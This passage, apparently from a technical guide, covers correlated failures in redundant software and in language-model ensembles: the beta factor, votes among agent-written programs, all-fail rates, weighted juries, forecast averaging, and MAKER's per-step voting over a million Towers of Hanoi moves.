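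Eckhardt and Lee also showed that as the number of versions grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all possible programs fail. A large vote is almost always wrong on those inputs and almost always right where fewer than half fail. In one of their invented examples, versions fail 0.02% of the time on average, and no more than 10% of programs fail on any input. Using five versions lowers the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five orders if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough with independent failures. In another example, 60% of programs fail on a certain group of inputs and none fail elsewhere, so every extra pair of versions raises the system's failure rate.

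### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, so each method has its own difficulty function. For one version from method A and one from method B,

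probability that both fail = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the methods tend to produce programs that fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two methods each have the failure rate from the earlier example, 1% overall and 10% on the hard tenth of inputs. If their hard inputs don't overlap, they never fail together. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they fail together exactly as often as independence predicts. If half are, they fail together five times as often as that. Two methods can therefore differ a good deal and still be far from independent.

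Real programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) had teams in England, Norway and Finland write a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor. Bishop reports that a follow-up study switched individual faults on and off to measure how often each pair caused a joint failure. Some pairs caused far fewer joint failures than independence predicts. In such a pair, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other program's fault only a wrong 0, so the two could never both be wrong on the same input.

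But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way at the time to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They still recommended using different methods rather than a single one, provided the methods are equally reliable and only one version has to work, as with two separate shutdown systems for a reactor. If the second method is much less reliable, using the better method for both versions can be safer.

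Majority votes don't come with the same assurance. Suppose three types of input each make up 0.5% of all inputs. Method A always fails on types 1 and 2, method B on types 2 and 3, and method C on types 1 and 3. Each method fails on 1% of inputs, but two of the three fail on each type, so the vote fails on all three types, or 1.5% of inputs. This is an extreme case, but Littlewood and colleagues confirm that mixing methods can make a vote of three worse than using one method throughout. Anyone who combines three different models in a vote has to measure how their failures overlap.

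### A ceiling on the gain

Difficulty functions explain joint failures well, but measuring them for a new system requires many versions to compare. Safety engineers usually use a single number instead, the beta factor or shared fraction β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that affect all the redundant components at once. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it remains the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers industrial safety systems.

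If a component fails with probability p, it fails from a shared cause with probability βp. The rest of its failures, (1−β)p, are independent. A shared cause defeats every component, so however many of them there are, the system fails with probability at least βp. This limits the redundancy gain:

redundancy gain ≤ p / (βp) = 1/β.

If p = 1% and a tenth of failures are shared, the shared cause makes all three components fail together 0.1% of the time. Each component also fails independently 0.9% of the time, so at least two of the three fail this way about 0.024% of the time. The system therefore fails about 0.124% of the time, a gain of about 8 over a single component. The table gives the gain for other shared fractions at the same p.

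| Shared fraction | Gain, majority of three | Gain, majority of five | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34 | about 1,000 | none |
| 1% | 26 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 13 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.97 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a shared fraction of 10%, two extra components raise the gain only from 8.1 to 9.9, and any further components could add at most 0.1 in total. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) puts the typical shared fraction at about 10% and sees little benefit in more than two or three identical units.

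The ceiling also limits how much better components can increase the gain from voting. If failures are independent, lowering p from 1% to 0.1% raises the gain of a three-way vote about tenfold. If a tenth of failures are shared, the gain rises only from 8.1 to 9.8. The system still becomes about twelve times more reliable, but nearly all of that comes from the tenfold improvement in the components themselves.

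Estimating β is harder than using it. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, describes a checklist in IEC 61508 with about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of technology and staff training. The checklist gives values of β between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that make safety decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and parts such as valves. These ranges imply ceilings of 20 to 200 and 10 to 100, respectively. But IEC (2010), the body that publishes the standard, presents the method as one for hardware-related failures, so it would be a mistake to use these values for software or language models. When three identical copies of a program run on identical inputs, the shared fraction for a bug is 100%.

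The model also assumes that a shared cause affects every component or none, as Rausand points out. In Knight and Leveson's data, the gain of 19 from three versions corresponds to a shared fraction of about 5%, so the model would cap the gain at 20. Yet their counts imply a gain of about 73 from a majority vote of five versions. Most joint failures affected only a few of the 27 versions and none affected more than eight, so any majority vote of seventeen or more would have been right on all one million inputs. A β estimated from two or three components can therefore underestimate the gain from larger votes. It sets a firm limit only for causes that affect every component, such as an error in the specification.

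### Where the shared faults came from

Bishop's review traces many common faults to incomplete or ambiguous specifications. Programmers have to guess at whatever a specification leaves open, and several may guess wrong in the same way. In the KFK experiment, a German study of reactor protection, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had removed most of the coding errors but very few of the faults that could affect several versions at once. Ordinary quality control can therefore lower the failure rate while raising the shared fraction of failures.

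PODS had experienced programmers and good quality control, and comparing its versions revealed no design faults, only faults caused by omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. The teams often interpreted these differently, so five faults appeared in only one version each, where a vote can correct them. Two others appeared in two of the three versions. A later rerun exposed one more common fault in the supposedly perfect programs, which had survived because the acceptance test was itself wrong and comparing versions can't reveal an error that all of them share.

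Later projects controlled the specification more tightly. When one team's question exposed a problem, a coordinator sent the correction to every team and checked that they had acted on it. In the six-language flight-control experiment, this left only two common specification faults among the 93 faults. One came from illegible text and the other from a team missing a correction. The next experiment, by the University of Iowa and the aerospace company Rockwell, found no specification faults after acceptance testing, and a majority vote among three versions was on average about 13 times as reliable as a single version. Bishop credits this largely to better programs with fewer common faults.

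In the NASA experiment, by contrast, many versions shared faults because the programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. Bishop gives an average gain of only 4 for three versions. Figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, which cites an earlier report on the same programs, imply a gain of about 30, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Each team could work from a separately written specification, but Bishop warns that these specifications may not mean the same thing, in which case correct programs would disagree. More precise notation reduced specification faults more dependably. A language model's specification is its prompt and any accompanying documents. Three models given the same ambiguous instruction may all misread it in the same way, so a designer should probably clarify the instructions before adding a second or third model.

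## Find out whether components fail together: AI models

Coding agents remove the main cost of N-version programming, which is hiring a separate team to write each version of a program. But the versions may not fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students.

### Forty-eight programs written by agents

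The researchers gave the original interceptor specification and fifteen worked examples to five agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The systems ran 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random test cases. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output.

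On one million random inputs, 27 of the 48 admitted programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 29.2, far above any usual threshold for rejecting independence. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131, a redundancy gain of 3, compared with about 19 for the human-written programs.

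The published counts fit a simple pattern in which eighteen of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others both fail on the remaining ten. A vote of three therefore fails 419 times if it includes at least two of the eighteen, as 31% of possible trios do, and hardly ever fails otherwise. More than two thirds of the trios had no failures. Using five programs instead of three would lower the average number of failures only from 131 to about 111.

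One very poor program inflates even the gain of 3. It failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and a vote easily overrules it. Without it, the average program fails about 173 times and the average vote about 123 times, a gain of 1.4.

Most of the shared failures come from one geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions in the specification depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. For a nearly flat triangle, the circumcircle is much larger. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake therefore reports that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

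The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. The entrance test was unlikely to catch it, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random cases. The specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, which caused failures in programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Clearer wording could prevent that kind of failure, but it probably wouldn't stop an agent from choosing the wrong circle.

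Codex was the only system whose admitted programs, all eleven of them, had no failures. Anyone who picked Codex and ran a single program would have done better than the average vote of three. But that choice relies on hindsight, because Ron and colleagues needed a trusted reference program and a million test inputs to tell the good programs from the bad. A buyer without those would pick a program with at least one failure 44% of the time, and a trio with at least one failure 32% of the time. Voting gave some protection against a bad choice, but finding out which agent was best helped more.

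### Which differences help

A single specification can't show how common such shared mistakes are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. Most of the models were small or already dated, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard to be informative, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They measured reliability as the share of cases in which a program, or a majority vote, passed every remaining test for a problem.

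Reliability was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Going from one program to five therefore cut the failure rate from 12% to 9%, a redundancy gain of only 1.3. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of five would have reached roughly 0.95. The table shows how much of the improvement available under independence the votes achieved, depending on what their programs had in common.

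| | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

On these programming problems, mixing models made the most difference. Mixing languages helped somewhat, and mixing prompts hardly helped, even though one of the three prompt styles explicitly asked for an unconventional solution. Varying the wording may still help with agents that misread certain phrasings.

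In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, changing the model or programming language often made no difference to which inputs programs failed on. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of those from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of those from the same system. The share was also 55% for pairs written in different languages.

Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Nogueira and colleagues scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations its number of shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Part of that increase arises because the score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. Converted into ordinary correlations, the averages are roughly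 0.68 and 0.77. Even this smaller increase is a drawback for anyone who adds components to handle unusual inputs.

Programs can also share a fault without failing on the same tests. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same basic flaw. They used only totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. A different set of tests could have made these programs look much more alike. Low overlap on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that two components are different.

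The best pair of models in the study, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97 when combined. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Some failures are beyond the reach of any vote. A vote adopts one of the answers its members give, and so does a router, a program that sends each question to the model it expects to do best. If every member is wrong, whatever answer the system adopts is wrong too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, builds on this to limit what any such combination can achieve. Let a be the all-fail rate, the share of questions on which every model in the pool is wrong. Then

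accuracy of any vote or router ≤ 1 − a,

and the most that a combination can gain over the best single model is

(failure rate of the best model) − a.

The limit doesn't apply to a system that reads the members' answers and then writes a new one, since the new answer could be right when all of theirs are wrong.

Chen measured the all-fail rate with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each estimate is based on a small number of questions.

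| Type of question | Questions | All models wrong | All-fail rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Graduate science, free answers | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to about 3%) |

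The programming estimate comes from 18 models and five problems, so two faulty answer keys would change it by 40%. The figures also depend on how many models are in the pool. Adding a model can lower the all-fail rate but never raise it, so any three of these 67 models will all fail at least as often as all 67 do, and usually more often.

The two science rows show how much the question format matters. Chen gave the models the same 79 questions in multiple-choice and free-answer form. At least one model got each multiple-choice question right, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them got the same ten questions wrong. Average accuracy also fell, from 66% to 51%. In a large pool, some model is likely to guess the right option, so a multiple-choice test can make joint failure look much rarer than it will be in work that has no options.

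#### Why comparing models in pairs is not enough

Studies of model diversity usually report how strongly the errors of two models correlate, averaged over all pairs. That average doesn't determine the all-fail rate. Suppose three models each fail on 10 of 100 questions, and any two of them fail together on exactly 2. All three could fail together on the same 2 questions, or on none.

| | Shared failures fall on the same questions | Each pair shares different questions |
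|---|---|---|
| Failures of each model | 10 | 10 |
| Failures shared by each pair | 2 | 2 |
| Questions on which all three fail | 2 | 0 |
| Questions on which at least two fail | 2 | 6 |

Every pairwise statistic is the same in both columns. In the left column, no combination can do better than 98%, and a majority vote achieves that. In the right column, a perfect router could reach 100%, but a majority vote could fail on six questions. So the all-fail rate isn't enough on its own either. It limits the best possible combination, while a vote's failure rate depends on how often a majority fails.

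Chen also checked how far pairwise correlations mislead in practice, using a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that turns them into a prediction for the whole group. It predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.1% of the 330 mathematics questions, but the observed rate was 5.2%. Using each pair's own correlation instead of the average raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The predictions were probably too low because every model fails the same few questions, however much the models differ on the rest. These questions act like the shared causes behind the beta factor, so adding models doesn't help with them.

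Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found that the same kind of copula matched the errors of 12 models well, including how many failed at once. Two details help reconcile this with Chen's result. In Chen's data, the prediction was accurate for two models and got steadily worse as the pool grew, and Turkmen and colleagues used true-or-false questions, which are easy to guess. Pairwise correlations may therefore be good enough for a small pool, but counting joint failures is easy and requires no statistical model.

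#### Bounding the gain from one sample

One set of graded answers is enough to estimate the most that combining models could gain. Every candidate model answers the same n questions, and K is the number of questions that all of them fail. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard calculation, uses n and K to give a lower limit for the all-fail rate. Subtracting this limit from the best model's failure rate gives the largest gain that any vote or router could plausibly deliver.

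For the 330 mathematics questions, K was 17 and the lower limit was 3.0%. The best model failed on 16.4%, so no vote or router could gain more than about 13.4 percentage points, a bound too loose to rule out any combination. If the best model had failed on only 5%, the same K would limit the gain to 2 points, and a buyer could reject any combination that needed a larger gain to pay for itself. If a sample contains no joint failures, the lower limit is zero and the calculation cannot rule out any combination.

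A large possible gain also doesn't guarantee an actual one. On multiple-choice science questions, the best model scored 84.6%, but for every question at least one model in the pool was right, leaving 15.4 points to gain. Chen tested no routers on those questions, but tested four on an easier mixture. The most successful captured 9% of the possible gain, with a margin of error that included zero. Another, a language model given a description of each candidate's strengths, sent every question to the same model. Apparently, a question's wording is little help in predicting which model will get it right.

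### When a vote loses to its best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, and four of the models scored higher than that individually.

The 15 models averaged about 0.75, so voting lowered the failure rate from roughly 25% to 16%. But a user could instead run the best model alone, which failed on only 9.5% of the questions. The definition of redundancy gain used so far compares a system with one of its components. When the components differ in quality, the best one is the fairer comparison.

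There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, so a perfect router would have scored 0.984. The vote scored far lower because models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their errors could form a majority.

The five questions show why joint failures need to be examined individually as well as counted. In two of them the correct option was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose a concrete answer instead. A third referred to a government resolution that the models had not been given, a fourth was ambiguous, and the fifth concerned a contested legal doctrine. Only some of these failures reflect a lack of legal knowledge, and supplying the missing resolution would help more than adding a sixteenth model.

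The Colombian study gave models that scored below 0.6 the same weight as the best, which may make it seem an unfair test of voting. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested smaller groups, forming all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models and comparing each group's majority vote with its best member on 356 difficult multiple-choice questions. The vote beat the best member in 10% of the groups.

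This comparison slightly favours the best member, because Kim identified it on the same questions used for scoring. When half of the questions were used to identify the best member and the other half for scoring, the vote beat that member in 19% of the groups. In every group, at least one member correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong, but a plain vote seldom selected those correct answers.

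Kim also examined five measures of diversity that designers might use to choose models. Several of them mostly measure weakness. For any two models,

average failure rate = share of questions on which both fail + half the share on which exactly one fails.

Weak models fail more often, so they usually disagree more with other models, and a designer who looks for disagreement will tend to pick them. One measure, the share of questions on which at least one of two models is wrong, ranked the groups almost exactly by average failure rate. After Kim adjusted for accuracy, groups whose members failed together more often gained less from voting. This was the only relationship that kept the same direction in nearly every test, but the effect was modest, and it was weaker on hard questions.

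### Combinations that do better

Giving better models more weight removes part of the problem. If models fail independently and there are two possible answers, the best weight for a model that is right with probability r is log(r / (1 − r)). A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Five of the weaker models together have less weight than the stronger one.

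*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimated such weights for nine small models from their patterns of agreement, without using any correct answers. The method was right on 76.9% of 1,560 questions. It beat the best single model by 2.0 points (95% interval 0.5 to 3.6) and a plain vote by 13.9 points, so the plain vote was about 12 points worse than the best model. Of the 13.9 points, 8.4 came from keeping all the answers a model gave over several runs, instead of only its top choice, and 5.5 came from the weights.

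Choosing the members well can also help. Turkmen and colleagues propose starting with the most informative model, then repeatedly adding the model whose answers add the most information about the correct answer, given the answers already collected. They tested this on medical exam questions converted into true-or-false statements. An ensemble of five models chosen this way was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for an ensemble of the five most accurate models.

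The most accurate models in that pool were mainly from OpenAI and made similar errors. The procedure chose two OpenAI models, then added one each from Qwen, Moonshot and Google. In one of the runs, the most accurate single model, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of about 16.9%, and adding the other four models reduced it by only roughly half a percentage point. A rival method that put more weight on diversity added models that were right only about two thirds of the time, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

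The mathematics behind the procedure explains why mixing providers helps. Suppose that an unlimited number of equally good models each fail with probability p, and that the copula's hidden correlation between any two of them is ρ. Even with the best possible rule for combining their answers, the failure rate can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. For models that fail 20% of the time, a correlation of 0.75, typical within OpenAI's family on the medical questions, gives a floor of 16.6%. A correlation of 0.45, typical between families, gives 10.5%. Since the copula underestimated joint failure in Chen's large pool, the real floor could be higher.

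Chen found a similar benefit from mixing models of about equal quality. Three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than three runs of the best one, and did better in all 60 random splits of the data. On competition mathematics the advantage was 2.0 points, which could have been chance. A plain vote among three models from the wider pool of 15, where quality varied more, was on average less accurate than the group's best model.

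#### Averaging forecasts

Forecasts are easier to combine than answers, because a system can average probabilities without needing a majority. For forecasts p₁ to p_B of an event, with average p̄ and outcome y (1 if it happens, 0 if not),

(p̄ − y)² = average of (p_i − y)² − average of (p_i − p̄)².

The squared error of the average forecast is therefore never higher than the average of its members' squared errors, and it is lower by exactly the variance of their forecasts. If two models put the probability of an event at 0.6 and 0.9 and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.085, while the average forecast of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.0625. The average forecast can still be worse than the better model's, which here has a squared error of 0.01.

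In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. The best team used a specially trained open model twice and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 once each. Grok 4 was only third when forecasting alone, but was the hardest to replace. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other.

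This is encouraging but thin evidence that a model's errors can matter as much as its accuracy. The team was the best of 101 on the same 113 questions that produced its score, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The rules also allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, so a team of five forecasts from the best model was not tested.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports less hopeful results from 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three models tended to overestimate how likely events were. The correlation is partly a result of the method. Each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, so even unrelated guesses near 50% would have strongly correlated errors. The shared tendency to overestimate is more serious, because averaging the models' forecasts can't remove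 a bias they all share.

### A procedure for measuring joint failure

Measuring how often components fail together requires a sample of graded tasks in the same format as the real work, such as free-form questions if the system will give free-form answers. A few hundred tasks can reveal a large overlap in failures, but detecting rarer failures takes more. The following steps work for models, agents and programs.

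1. Run every candidate on every task, without letting the candidates see each other's work. Run the strongest candidate several times, since repeated runs of one model are the simplest alternative to a mixture.
2. Record whether each output was right, and keep the wrong outputs as well, to see how often they agree.
3. Use half of the tasks to choose the best single model, the members of the combination and any weights. Use the other half only for comparing them.
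4. On the second half, count the tasks on which the best model fails, those on which all members fail, and those on which the vote fails. Apply the real voting rule to the recorded outputs instead of calculating its failure rate from a formula.
5. Compare the vote with the best model, looking only at the tasks where one is right and the other wrong.

Suppose the second half has 1,000 tasks, and models A, B and C fail on 40, 50 and 60 of them. A vote counts as failed if at least two models give wrong outputs.

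| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All three fail | 12 |
| Only A and B fail | 8 |
| Only A and C fail | 6 |
| Only B and C fail | 10 |
| Vote fails (sum of the rows above) | 36 |
| Vote would fail if failures were independent | about 7 |

Model A, the best of the three, fails on 40 tasks and the vote fails on 36, a redundancy gain of only 1.1. The vote corrects A on the 14 tasks where only A fails, and wrongly overrules it on the 10 where only B and C fail. Even this small gain may be luck, since 24 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 more than half the time. A perfect router could have avoided 28 of A's 40 failures, so the sample doesn't rule out a better way of combining these models, but it gives no reason to pay for a plain vote.

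A small sample can show no joint failures even when models do sometimes fail together. If none occur in n tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A sample of 300 tasks therefore can't rule out a joint failure rate of 1%, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without a joint failure.

Someone should then read the tasks on which every member failed and set aside those with a wrong answer key, an ambiguous instruction or a missing document. The remaining tasks show what kind of component to look for next. For example, if all three models compute the wrong circle, a short program that tests a few flat triangles would catch the error in all of them.

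## Choose a structure: voting on many small steps

Most of the voting measured so far was on whole answers, and it helped little because models tend to fail on the same hard questions. Voting is more likely to correct slips on easy steps, because a second run seldom repeats them. In a long task made up of easy steps, voting on each step can correct a slip before the next step builds on it.

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin have taken this idea furthest. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, their system, MAKER, used a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to complete 1,048,575 steps in a row without an error. This is probably the strongest published case for using redundancy instead of a better model.

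### How MAKER works

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million.

MAKER calls the model separately for each step. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of all the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which ordinary code puts into the next call. Since each call leaves out the rest of the solution, the input doesn't grow as the task goes on. In tests with different numbers of disks, the error rate per step stayed about the same.

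For each step, MAKER collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. The million-step run used k = 3, so a step took three calls if the first three answers matched and more if they didn't.

MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and generates a new one. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated a disk as movable although another disk lay on top of it, so it found three legal moves instead of one and kept going over them until it reached the length limit. Long replies were so rare that discarding them didn't change the average error rate much. The main benefit of both rules was that fewer steps had two wrong answers in their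 first two votes.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose the model answers some step correctly with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for voting, because wrong votes split among different answers are less likely to outnumber the correct ones.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k correct ones, and its probability is p^(j+k) (1−p)^j. Now swap the correct and wrong votes. The mirrored sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^j (1−p)^(j+k). The original is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever the value of j. Every possible vote has such a mirror image, and one answer is certain to get k ahead eventually, so

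probability that the correct answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead divides a step's failure rate by about 99. With a lead of 3, a step fails about once in 970,000 times. Over 1,048,575 steps, that gives 1.08 expected errors, so the whole task succeeds about 34% of the time. A lead of 4 raises the success rate to about 99%.

The table gives the smallest lead that finishes the million steps with at least a 95% chance of no error.

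| One call is right | Lead needed | Average calls per step | Calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |
| 99.99% | 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 million |

To have the same chance without voting, a model could make only about one error in 20 million steps. GPT-4.1-mini made roughly one in 1,000, so a better model would have needed to be about 20,000 times more reliable. The developers estimated that GPT-4.1-mini was also the cheapest of the proprietary models they compared.

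The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. With s steps, the chance of any error is about s × ((1−p)/p)^k. To keep this below some limit δ, the lead must satisfy

k ≥ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1−p)),

so it grows with the logarithm of s. Each call adds a correct vote with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1−p, which moves the lead forward by 2p−1 on average. Getting k ahead therefore takes about k/(2p−1) calls, and the whole task takes about s × k/(2p−1), which grows as s ln s. At p = 0.99, a task a thousand times as long needs a lead of 6 instead of 4, and so costs about 1,500 times as much.

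This holds only if each call covers very few steps. When a call covers several, two votes match only if they agree on all of them. With p = 0.99, a call that covers 100 steps gets all of them right 37% of the time. By the cost formula in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, finishing the million steps with 100 steps per call costs about twice as much as with one. At 1,000 steps per call, it costs about 17,000 times as much as with one.

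### What the result depends on

Voting finds the answer that the model gives most often, so it only works if that answer is correct. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of 3 votes picks the correct answer in 23% of cases. Requiring a lead of 10 picks it in less than 2%, so more votes make the system worse.

The condition applies to every step, and average accuracy can be high even when one step is weak. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on one step and always right on the others. With a lead of 3, the whole task has a 7% chance of failing because of that step.

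Step 10,241 of MAKER's run was such a step. It took 18 votes to decide, which would be practically impossible at the model's usual error rate. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the published examples of wrong replies, the top disk was number 2, but the model took the first disk on the list, number 14, to be the top one and moved disk 13 onto it.

The wrong replies gave the same move, but some listed disk 13 at the start of the peg and others at the end, so MAKER counted them as two different answers. If only these two and the correct answer received votes, the correct one got between eight and ten of the 18. The wrong replies together got about as many, so a wrong answer could easily have won if they had all listed the disks in the same order. However, extra samples taken afterwards favoured the correct answer over each wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues suggest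 rewording the prompt between samples to make such repeated errors less likely. Marking the top disk in the prompt might have prevented this error.

A small trial would probably have missed the problem. Before the full run, the developers tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and it never failed the same step both times. But at about one error per 1,000 steps, each run would have contained only about ten errors, so even a repeat rate of 25% could have produced no repeats.

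The prompt also told the model how to solve the puzzle. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. MAKER therefore shows that voting can make a model reliable at carrying out a known plan. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where the plan may be wrong, because this kind of voting counts exact matches and two reasonable plans can differ.

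### Beyond the Towers of Hanoi

A few lines of code also solve the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to study execution over many steps, not to get solutions. But the comparison with single models is now dated. Cognizant reports in its own account of the work that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 failed completely beyond eight disks, which take 255 moves. Those models date from early 2025, and the MAKER experiments left out models with access to tools. A current agent that can run code would probably write the short program and finish in seconds. Many tasks that needed splitting in 2025 may now fit into one run, so it makes sense to try a current model on its own first.

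The developers' only other test was multiplication, using a version of MAKER that also has to find the steps itself. It repeatedly splits a problem into two simpler ones, solves the parts and combines the results, with a vote at each stage. With enough votes, GPT-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and reached 95% on six-digit numbers. The result is encouraging because nobody supplied the plan, but multiplication problems split in an obvious way and have a single correct answer.

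Most evidence from more practical work concerns votes on whole answers. *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) reports that a voting component with four agents raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 58.8% to 71.3% over eight benchmarks. The failure rate fell from 41.2% to 28.7%, a redundancy gain of 1.4, similar to the modest gains from other whole-answer votes.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers some theoretical support for MAKER's design, presenting it as an example of the general principle that short steps with a cross-check at each one can keep errors from building up. However, the theory covers agents that fail by giving no usable answer, and a confident wrong answer is the more serious danger in a vote.

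### What gets lost between agents

MAKER's puzzle is also convenient because the positions of its 20 disks fit on a few lines, so each call can receive all the information it needs. In most long tasks, an agent that takes over from another gets a summary, which may leave something out.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models when splitting a task is worth this loss. A single agent keeps all the earlier material in its context but may fail more often as that material accumulates. A fresh agent has less to read but depends on the note left by the previous agent.

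To add these effects up, the model measures the loss at each step as −ln(probability of success). Suppose that every step adds a tokens of material, that every token in view adds λ to the loss on a step, that a note is n tokens long, and that each handoff adds a loss of h. If a new agent takes over after every step, splitting wins on tasks with more than

2(h + λn) / (λa)

steps. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, a step adds 400 tokens, a note has 300, λ is five in a million and h is 0.02, which means that a handoff causes a failure about 2% of the time. The formula gives 21.5, so a single agent is better for up to 21 steps.

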